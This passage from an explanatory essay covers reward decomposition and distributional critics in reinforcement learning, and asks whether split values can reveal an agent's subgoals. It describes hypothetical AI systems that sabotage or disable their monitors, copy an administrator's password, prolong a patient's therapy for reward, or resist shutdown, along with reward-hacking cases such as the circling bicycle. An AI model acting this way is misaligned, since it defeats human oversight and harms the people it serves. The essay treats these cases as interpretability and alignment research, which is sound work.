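Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fix the probabilities and learn the sizes. With two outputs, each size θᵢ stands for half of the probability, and the update is

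θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(τᵢ − 1[r + γz′ < θᵢ])

Here z′ is a return drawn from the next state's distribution, τ is 0.25 for the lower output and 0.75 for the upper one, and the bracket is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimates at K are 0 and 5 and α is 0.1. A target of 7.1 raises them by 0.025 and 0.075, and a target of −1.9 lowers them by 0.075 and 0.025. The two targets are equally common, so the lower estimate drifts down to −1.9 and the upper one drifts up to 7.1. The designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns beforehand.

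Both agents still pick the action with the highest average return. Even so, C51 had the best results of its time on Atari games, and the quantile version raised the median score by a further 33%. Bellemare and colleagues believe predicting the distribution makes learning more stable.

The predicted spread describes randomness in the returns, not uncertainty in the critic's estimate, so a badly trained critic can assign all probability to a single return and be wrong.

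The predicted distribution can also fail to converge while the agent is still choosing its policy. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. If the tie-breaking rule keeps switching between them, the predicted distribution keeps changing while its average stays at 0. Component values depend on tie-breaking in the same way.

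### Same distribution, different sources

Suppose the only rewards are treasure and coins, each pays either 10 or nothing, and there is no discount.

| How the rewards arrive | Total return | Component values (treasure, coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure always pays, coins never do | Always 10 | (10, 0) |
| A fair toss decides which of them pays | Always 10 | (5, 5) |
| Each pays half the time, independently | 0, 10 or 20, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% | (5, 5) |
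| Half the time both pay, otherwise neither | 0 or 20, with equal probability | (5, 5) |

A perfect distributional critic gives the same output for the first two rows. No calculation on that output can produce (10, 0) for one row and (5, 5) for the other, so the return distribution doesn't determine the component values. The component values don't determine the return distribution either, because the last three rows have the same component values but different return distributions. The two kinds of critic must agree only on the average total, which is 10 in every row.

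An observer who knows what each reward is worth can sometimes guess the source. In the maze, a return of 7.1 from K has to include the treasure, because the coin is worth only 2. But that knowledge comes from the observer, and it wouldn't help if two sources gave the same reward.

Even a critic that learns a separate distribution for each component can't distinguish the last three rows. In all three, the return from treasure is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and so is the return from coins. To tell them apart, a critic has to learn the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of component returns.

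### Learning which rewards come together

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a critic, MD3QN. For each action it outputs 200 samples, each a list with one possible return per component. If a fair toss decides between treasure and coins, about half the samples should be (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). Averaging the samples gives the value of each component, and summing each sample gives the distribution of the total return.

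The update multiplies every sample at the next state by the discount and adds the list of rewards the agent just received. All the components share one next action, as in Q-decomposition. Training then reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the old and new samples, a measure of distance between distributions that, with suitable settings, is zero only when they match.

Zhang and colleagues tested MD3QN on small mazes shown as images, with an agent that moved at random. In the first maze, collecting either reward ruled out the other. In the second, the agent got both rewards or neither, and the third had four rewards linked in more complicated ways. The predicted samples closely matched the true ones in all three, but this result depended heavily on the set-up. A different network design raised the distance from the true distribution from 0.026 to 1.541, and poor settings for the distance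 measure raised it to 1.348.

The joint distribution matters most when an agent has to meet several requirements at once. Suppose an agent needs both treasure and coins. One route brings exactly one of them, with equal chances. Another brings both 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. Adding the separate probabilities gives the first route the higher score, 1.0 to 0.8, and so does multiplying them, 0.25 to 0.16, even though the first route never brings both. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with three colours of reward. The agent that used the joint distribution met all three requirements significantly more often than agents that added or multiplied separate probabilities.

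In six Atari games, the extra information helped less. MD3QN matched or beat HRA, but in several games it did no better than a distributional critic that predicts only the total return. The researchers suspect that Atari scores may not depend on the joint distribution. The comparison with HRA is also hard to interpret because HRA, unlike MD3QN, maximises each component separately.

### What happens as components multiply?

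MD3QN needs 200 outputs for each component of each action. With four components and five actions, that makes 4,000 outputs, which is still manageable, while an ordinary decomposed critic needs 20. A grid of fixed return sizes, as in C51, grows much faster because it needs a probability for every combination of sizes across the components. With 20 sizes per component, two components need 400 probabilities, three need 8,000 and four need 160,000.

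Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues showed how the error depends on this choice in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For a grid with m points and d components, the error bound depends on m^(1/d), the number of points along each side. For samples, the bound grows only polynomially with d. Under one common distance measure, doubling the number of components requires roughly twice as many samples to keep the same bound. However, that guarantee applies to a method that can draw next states from a known model of the environment. Nobody had proved that temporal-difference learning with samples, as in MD3QN, converges.

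Grids have a proof, but the usual argument works only for one reward. Temporal-difference learning sees one target at a time, so the argument requires that fitting each target to the grid and then averaging give the same result as averaging first and then fitting. Wiltzer and colleagues restored this property for two or more rewards by letting some of the "probabilities" be negative, as long as they all add up to 1. Converting the result back into real probabilities adds little to the error bound when the discount is close to 1.

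The two designs were compared on 100 small random environments with two components, where each design predicted the distribution of the total under new reward weights. The grid became much more accurate with more points. The sample method did well with few samples but barely improved with more, and the researchers think it got stuck in poor solutions. With three components, the grid could still be more accurate than the sample method, but it needed far more points.

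In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) compare joint distributions through many one-dimensional projections, each a weighted sum of the component returns. Suppose one action always yields 10 from treasure, and another yields 10 from either treasure or coins at random. With weights of 1 and 1, both actions give 10 every time. With weights of 1 and −1, the first still gives 10 every time, but the second gives either 10 or −10. The authors prove that repeated exact updates converge when all the components share a discount, and a variant that uses the projection with the largest difference covers more general discounts. They tested the method on a toy chain, a grid shown as images and some Atari games, so how well it works with dozens of components remains open.

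Even an exact joint distribution covers only the amounts and their sources. The door and the tunnel would still give K the same one.

### Can an agent find the components by itself?

All of these critics need a reward that already comes in parts. For the Atari games, Zhang and colleagues inferred the parts from the size of each score. Their rule for Ms. Pac-Man puts every 200-point reward in the same component, however the agent earned it. It would split a reward of 500 into 100 for one component and 400 for another. The rule is sensible when each source gives a distinctive amount of reward.

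An agent that receives only the total can't work out the components from experience alone. Take any split into r₁ and r₂, and any function f of the state and action. Then

(r₁ + f) + (r₂ − f) = r₁ + r₂

Each step's total reward is unchanged, so the composite value, the best policy and the distribution of the total return don't change either, but the component values do. At K in the original maze, they are 9 for treasure and −1.9 for energy. If f is 3 for the step through the door and 0 elsewhere, they become 12 and −4.9. If f is −3 for that step instead, they become 6 and 1.1, and using energy appears to be a benefit. All three pairs add up to 7.1, so no amount of data about the total can distinguish them.

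Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, call this an "endless array of different decompositions". Some are useless, such as giving each component an equal share of every reward. Others, such as the separate channels for positive and negative rewards that Fatemi and Tavakoli discuss, are convenient for an algorithm. Choosing one requires an assumption about what makes a good component.

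Grimm and Singh assume that an agent should be able to collect each component without collecting the others. For each component they train a policy to collect it, and they score a split by how much each policy collects of its own component, minus how much it collects of the rest. Suppose an agent can reach either of two prizes worth 10, but not both:

| Split | Own component | Other component | Score |
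|---|---|---|---|
| One prize in each component | 10 + 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Half of each prize in each component | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 0 |
| Both prizes in one component | 10 + 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The last score varies because the policy for the empty component has nothing to aim for and may pick up a prize by accident.

In a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, the method gave each corner its own component when it had four components, and divided the grid into halves when it had two. Some runs failed by grouping three or all four corners in one component, so Grimm and Singh gave more weight to whichever component was weakest, and in their main experiments kept the best of four runs. The method also has to restart the environment repeatedly from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a robot.

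*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for restarts. Its network predicts a separate return distribution for each of two or three channels and combines them into a distribution for the total. Only the total can be checked against experience. For example, if two channels independently return 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. An extra training term favours channels whose best actions lead to different total returns.

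This calculation assumes that the channels are independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they usually aren't, but a version without the assumption performed much worse. The assumption rules out some correct answers. If a fair toss decides whether the agent gets treasure worth 10 or coins worth 10, the total is always 10, and two independent amounts can have a constant sum only if both are constant. The network could assign 10 to one channel and 0 to the other, or always 5 to each, but it couldn't represent that each channel yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half.

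The split agents clearly outscored Rainbow, the distributional agent they were built on, in six Atari games over three runs each, using the same total number of return sizes. In Seaquest, one channel accounted for most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers, and the other accounted for most of it when the submarine shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shooting channel soon ran out of oxygen. The split is recognisable, but the evidence comes from inspecting one game, and Lin and colleagues call the individual sub-rewards "arbitrary".

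A split that helps an agent learn may not be the one a designer has in mind. Grimm and Singh's network divides each reward into shares between 0% and 100%. On the last step of the maze, the agent receives 10 for the treasure and loses 1 for energy, for a total of 9. Every share of that total lies between 0 and 9, so even a perfectly trained network could never recover the 10 and the penalty of 1.

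## Can a value split by reward source tell a subgoal from a final goal?

In the key-and-door maze, the treasure is a final goal because the agent gets a reward for reaching it. The key is an instrumental subgoal, which matters only because it helps the agent reach the treasure. An ordinary critic gives a high value to the path towards either. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, calls this a missed opportunity. Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future kind of AI that could do most of what people do with their minds, to have something like a value function, in which final goals and subgoals would be "all mixed up".

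In one of the essay's examples, an AGI is thinking about its own thought processes. It may be planning to sabotage the tools that monitor it, or improving its thinking in a way its designers would approve of. In both cases, the critic outputs only a high value for the thought.

Byrnes proposes giving the system a separate value for each reward component and adding them up to make decisions. The policy would still learn from the total error. This is a decomposed critic with a joint policy, much like SAC-D, and readers of the essay pointed out related work, including Horde and successor features. Byrnes expects two benefits:

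- Designers could see which reward component is the "ultimate source" of a thought's value, however indirect the path from the thought to the reward.
- Designers could remove a component from the sum, and the system would stop counting it at once.

The vector could be quite informative. For example, Byrnes imagines an AGI with one reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. If a plan's value came mostly from the reward for last week's command, an operator would know that the AGI was still working on an old request.

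The second benefit addresses the delay between a change in reward and the change in behavior. Byrnes describes someone who became a football fan only to fit in with friends. If fitting in stopped feeling good, the person might keep watching football for a long time, until each habit that depended on that feeling had faded. An ordinary critic also corrects its values slowly after a reward changes. In the simplest case, the correction moves back about one step per episode. One reader objected that an agent with a model of the world could change its plans immediately. Psychologists use this difference between slow and immediate adjustment to study how mice learn. They change the reward at the end of a maze and check whether the mice need several more trips to adjust.

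If the agent chooses by comparing values, removing a component changes its choices at once, but, as with curiosity, the remaining values are still estimates for the old behaviour. Byrnes also suggests replacing the sum with the minimum, so that the agent takes an action only if every component's value for it is favourable. That would work badly with a component that is always negative. At S in the maze, the smallest component value is −2.71 for going right and −1 for going left, both for energy, so the agent would go left for the coin however much the treasure was worth.

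Byrnes guesses that the extra values would increase computation by a few per cent. MacGlashan and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for SAC-D, but the slowdown may be smaller in a system that does most of its computation elsewhere, as Byrnes expects an AGI to do.

Byrnes hopes only to make the value function less useless for interpretability, and splitting it by reward source would probably achieve that. But the separate values might not identify the sabotage in the example. Suppose the AGI has one reward for finishing tasks and another for good conduct. Reorganising its notes might be worth 5 for tasks and 0 for conduct. Disabling a monitor that keeps interrupting it might also be worth 5 and 0, if the AGI expects nobody to notice. Both plans serve the same reward and have the same two values, so the values can't distinguish them.

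### The same values with and without a key

The same problem arises in two versions of the maze. In the locked maze, the door opens only if the agent has picked up the key at K. In the open maze, K is an empty square and the door is unlocked. The agent takes the same steps and receives the same rewards in both mazes, so the vector at K is always (9, −1.9) for treasure and energy. The vector shows that the value comes from the treasure, but not whether the agent needs something at K or just passes through it.

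More training on the same route wouldn't distinguish the mazes. Each update uses only the reward and the estimate for the next state, which are the same in both mazes, so the values match after every trip. Splitting the value by time step or predicting the whole distribution of returns wouldn't distinguish the mazes either. The tally of future states that Yau and colleagues kept would also be the same in both.

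The difference matters if the maze changes. Suppose the designer opens a shortcut from S straight to D. In the open maze, the shortcut is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, which beats the 5.39 for going through K. In the locked maze, the agent arrives without the key, uses one more unit of energy pushing at the door, and the episode ends, so the shortcut is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. An observer with only the original vectors couldn't predict whether a well-trained agent would keep going to K.

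A software agent might open a settings page to reach another page or to copy an administrator's password. If both behaviors lead to the same task reward after the same number of steps, the component values are the same.

Separating the reward for entering a state from the value of what follows distinguishes the place where the agent receives the treasure from the places that lead to it, but it doesn't identify subgoals. Entering K brings (0, −1), with (9, −1.9) still to come, while entering the treasure room brings (10, −1), with nothing to come. This distinction is part of what Byrnes wanted. But S and D also have most of their value still to come, and so does K in the open maze. The separation shows that the value comes later, but not where the reward will arrive or what K contributes to getting it.

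### Comparing the door with and without the key

A better test uses the values of other states. If the state records whether the agent has been to K, the critic has two values for standing at the door. The correct ones are:

| State | Locked maze | Open maze |
|---|---|---|
| At D after visiting K | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| At D without visiting K | (0, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Difference | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |

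The difference shows the key's role. Visiting K adds 10 to the treasure value at the door in the locked maze and nothing in the open maze. A decomposed critic can therefore contain this information, but an observer has to compare two states to find it, because no single vector contains it.

The comparison also needs accurate values for a state that the agent may never visit. An agent that always goes through K never reaches the door without the key. In a table of values initialized to zero, the entry for that state stays at (0, 0) in both mazes, so the key wrongly appears to add 10 in the open maze. A neural network could make the opposite mistake by treating the door states with and without the key as nearly the same. It might predict about (10, −1) for both, and the key would then seem useless in the locked maze.

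Exploration helps if the shortcut exists. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time, with three actions to choose from at S, would take the shortcut on about 33 trips in 1,000, which is plenty for a table of this size. But in a longer task, reaching the informative state might take several unlikely actions in a row.

The size of the difference can also mislead. Suppose the agent could walk back from the door to K in one step. Arriving without the key would then be worth (8.1, −2.71), because the agent would fetch the key and return. The treasure difference would fall from 10 to 1.9, which measures the delay from going back for the key, although the door still couldn't be opened without it.

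The observer also has to choose what to compare. Checking a state's 20 yes-or-no features one at a time takes 20 comparisons. But if the agent holds two keys and either opens the door, taking away one key changes nothing, so each seems useless when tested alone. Testing every pair of features takes another 190 comparisons, and some roles might involve three or more features.

### How much of the value passes through K?

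The agent's route is easier to recover than the key's role. Pick a candidate state k, and divide every trip from s at the moment the agent first arrives at k. Let τ be the number of steps this takes. The return is then the discounted reward up to and including the step into k, plus γ^τ times the return from k onwards. Once the agent is at k, the expected return is V(k), however it got there. Averaging over trips gives

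V(s) = E[discounted reward until first reaching k] + E[γ^τ] V(k)

On trips that never reach k, the first term covers the whole return and γ^τ counts as 0. The equation holds for each component separately, as long as all of them use the same policy and discount. It also requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the state at K omitted something the agent had picked up earlier and would need later, the return after K would still depend on the route taken to get there.

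At S, the agent collects (0, −1) on the step into K, and the expected discount is 0.9:

(0, −1) + 0.9 × (9, −1.9) = (8.1, −2.71)

So all of the treasure value at S passes through K, along with 1.71 of the 2.71 energy penalty.

The division is more useful when the agent doesn't always go the same way. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at S to choose between left and right. It reaches K half the time, so the expected discount is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

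| Part of the value at S | Treasure | Coin | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before K, or without reaching K | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| From K onwards | 4.05 | 0 | −0.855 | 3.195 |
| Whole value | 4.05 | 1 | −1.855 | 3.195 |

The total value of S under this policy is still 3.195, as before. An observer can now see that the contributions from the coin and energy cancel out, and that the rest of the value depends on trips through K.

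A general value function can learn the lower part directly. Its target policy is the agent's own, its signal is 0 at every step, and it stops at K with a terminal signal of 0.9V(K). The termination function is 0 at K and 0.9 everywhere else. The prediction ends when the agent enters K, so the terminal signal has to include the discount for that last step. The agent then continues to the door. Sutton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a prediction about a race stops at the halfway point while the race continues.

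If the function also received the ordinary rewards as its signal, it would give 5.39 at S, which the critic already predicts, so the two parts have to stay separate to show anything new. It's simpler still to set the terminal signal to 0.9 and learn only the expected discount. The observer can multiply this discount by each component's value at K, then subtract each result from that component's value at S to get the other part. One extra prediction works for any number of components, and it doesn't have to be relearnt when the critic revises V(K).

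Each candidate state still needs its own prediction, so a robot with 10,000 possible positions would need 10,000 predictions unless one network took the candidate state as an input. The goal-conditioned networks described earlier aren't a direct substitute, because they usually assume the agent is trying to reach the goal. Such a network would give an expected discount of 0.9 for reaching K from S, but the expected discount is 0.45 for the agent that tosses a coin.

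An agent that already predicts its expected future visits can calculate the discount without new predictions. It divides the expected discounted visits to k from s by the expected discounted visits to k from k itself, counting the current visit. This corrects for return visits. In the maze, the agent visits K only once, so the discount at S is 0.9 / 1 = 0.9.

None of this shows that K is necessary, because the locked and open mazes have the same expected discount and the same division of value. At S, the treasure value that passes through D is also 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the amounts for different states overlap and can't be added as separate contributions. A large amount of treasure value would also pass through an unimportant square just in front of the door.

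To test whether K is necessary, an observer would have to find out what the agent could get without it. Suppose a second path of the same length leads from S to D through an empty square, and an agent in either maze happens to use K. If K is blocked, the agent in the open maze takes the other path and loses nothing. In the locked maze, the best remaining choice is the coin, so the value of S falls from 5.39 to 1. This test is good, but it requires the value of a policy that avoids K, and an agent that always goes to K has little experience of avoiding it.

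### Can the key have a reward channel of its own?

A designer who already knows the key matters could add a bonus for it and give that bonus its own value head. This seems to supply the missing label, but whether it explains anything depends on how the bonus works.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied the shaping rewards that designers add to guide learning. They showed that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form that came up earlier with novelty bonuses:

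F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is a score the designer gives each state. They also described how to build potentials from subgoals. Any bonus of another form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose Φ is 5 at K and D, where the agent has the key, and 0 at S and wherever an episode ends. On the right-hand route the bonuses are:

| Step | Bonus | Value of the bonus channel before the step |
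|---|---|---|
| S to K | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 |
| K to D | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −5 |
| D to treasure | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The agent receives 4.5 for fetching the key and later loses the same amount, after discounting. Going left brings no bonus, so the bonus channel's value at S is 0 for both actions.

The same happens on any trip, because the later potentials cancel and only the starting one remains:

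[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The bonus channel's value is therefore −Φ(s) for every action and every policy, provided the potential is 0 when an episode ends (or is bounded, if episodes never end). When we subtract one action's values from another's, as in a reward difference explanation, this channel always contributes 0, so it can't explain why the agent chose to fetch the key. Its values are even lowest at K and D, where the agent already has the key.

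The exact value for this channel is the same for every action, so any difference between actions in a trained critic is an estimation error. It also means the channel has no influence in the sense that MacGlashan and colleagues measure. In their Lunar Lander experiments, the shaping rewards had a large share of the influence, so either those rewards weren't exactly potential-based or the estimates were off.

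An ordinary bonus does affect the comparison. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 5 the first time it picks up the key and never has to give that reward back. Going right at S is then worth 8.1 for treasure, −2.71 for energy and 5 for the key. The key's large bar correctly shows part of the agent's reason for going right, because the designer has made the key worth having for its own sake. Without the treasure, going right would still be worth 5 − 2.71 = 2.29, compared with 1 for the coin, so the agent would keep fetching the key even though it no longer led to anything the agent could use.

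If the agent gets the bonus every time it enters K, it may abandon the treasure. Suppose it can walk back to S and return, using 1 unit of energy each way. With a bonus of 4, going back and forth forever is worth (4 − 1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 11.05, while collecting one bonus and then the treasure is worth 9.39. Going back and forth is worth more for any bonus above 3.61. The potential-based version avoids this because walking back to S gives a shaping reward of −5, which after discounting cancels the 4.5 for entering K.

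In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for moving a simulated bicycle towards its goal, and it learnt to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

A designer can also give the key channel a weight of 0, so that it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour and only counts expected visits to K, as successor features do. This avoids the false incentive. But the count at S would be 1 in both this maze and the open maze, so it shows that the agent is expected to visit K without showing why.

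### How small a bonus can cause trouble?

The bonus that makes the agent abandon the treasure in the maze is fairly large, but in some environments a much smaller one is enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with three states:

- In the common state, the agent receives 0 per step. It can try to move on, but succeeds with only a small probability ε.
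- In the instrumental state, it receives −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, it receives a large reward M, and then returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and averages 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 in the instrumental state instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, staying there gives 5 per step, while moving on averages only 1.03. So the agent stays, and by the true reward it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state, about 1% of the reward for the terminal goal, has the same effect here.

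Marklund and colleagues prove a broader result for this environment, using a faulty reward that mixes the true reward with the value function, so that states are rewarded partly for what they lead to. However small the share of value, the agent gets stuck in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their theorem covers only these three states, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to high-reward states and can easily linger in low-reward states that lead to them.

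It is safer to reward the exact advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state, both under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues note that this preserves the best policies, and the formula for potential-based shaping shows why. If the potential is the optimal value function, the expected reward plus the shaping bonus is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage. But they also report that agents in earlier experiments did poorly when the learnt reward only approximated the advantage.

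Designers can reward subgoals without intending to, because people often judge an action by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer their taste, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant that assumed she liked vegetables would cook more of them, when it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

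A common way to learn a reward from people's choices assumes that they compare only the rewards in the two sequences they are shown. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the learnt reward includes some of that future value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data comparing single steps from the same state, the learnt reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer sequences, the learnt reward is a mixture of reward and value.

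They describe agents that learnt to play Atari games from rewards of this kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. The agent needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further learnt reward. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

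Marklund and colleagues also discuss two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. An AI therapist might keep a patient practising brief resistance to a compulsion, because a cured patient would stop coming and the therapist would get no more reward. If people wanted an AI system to shut down, a learnt reward for steps towards shutdown could give it a reason to stay on and repeat those steps.

A decomposed critic wouldn't reveal this mistake by itself. If a learnt component rewarded the agent for reaching K, the critic would record K as a source of reward, and subtracting the immediate reward from the value would make K look like a final goal. K would in fact be a final goal for the agent, because it receives reward there, even though people only wanted it to reach the treasure.
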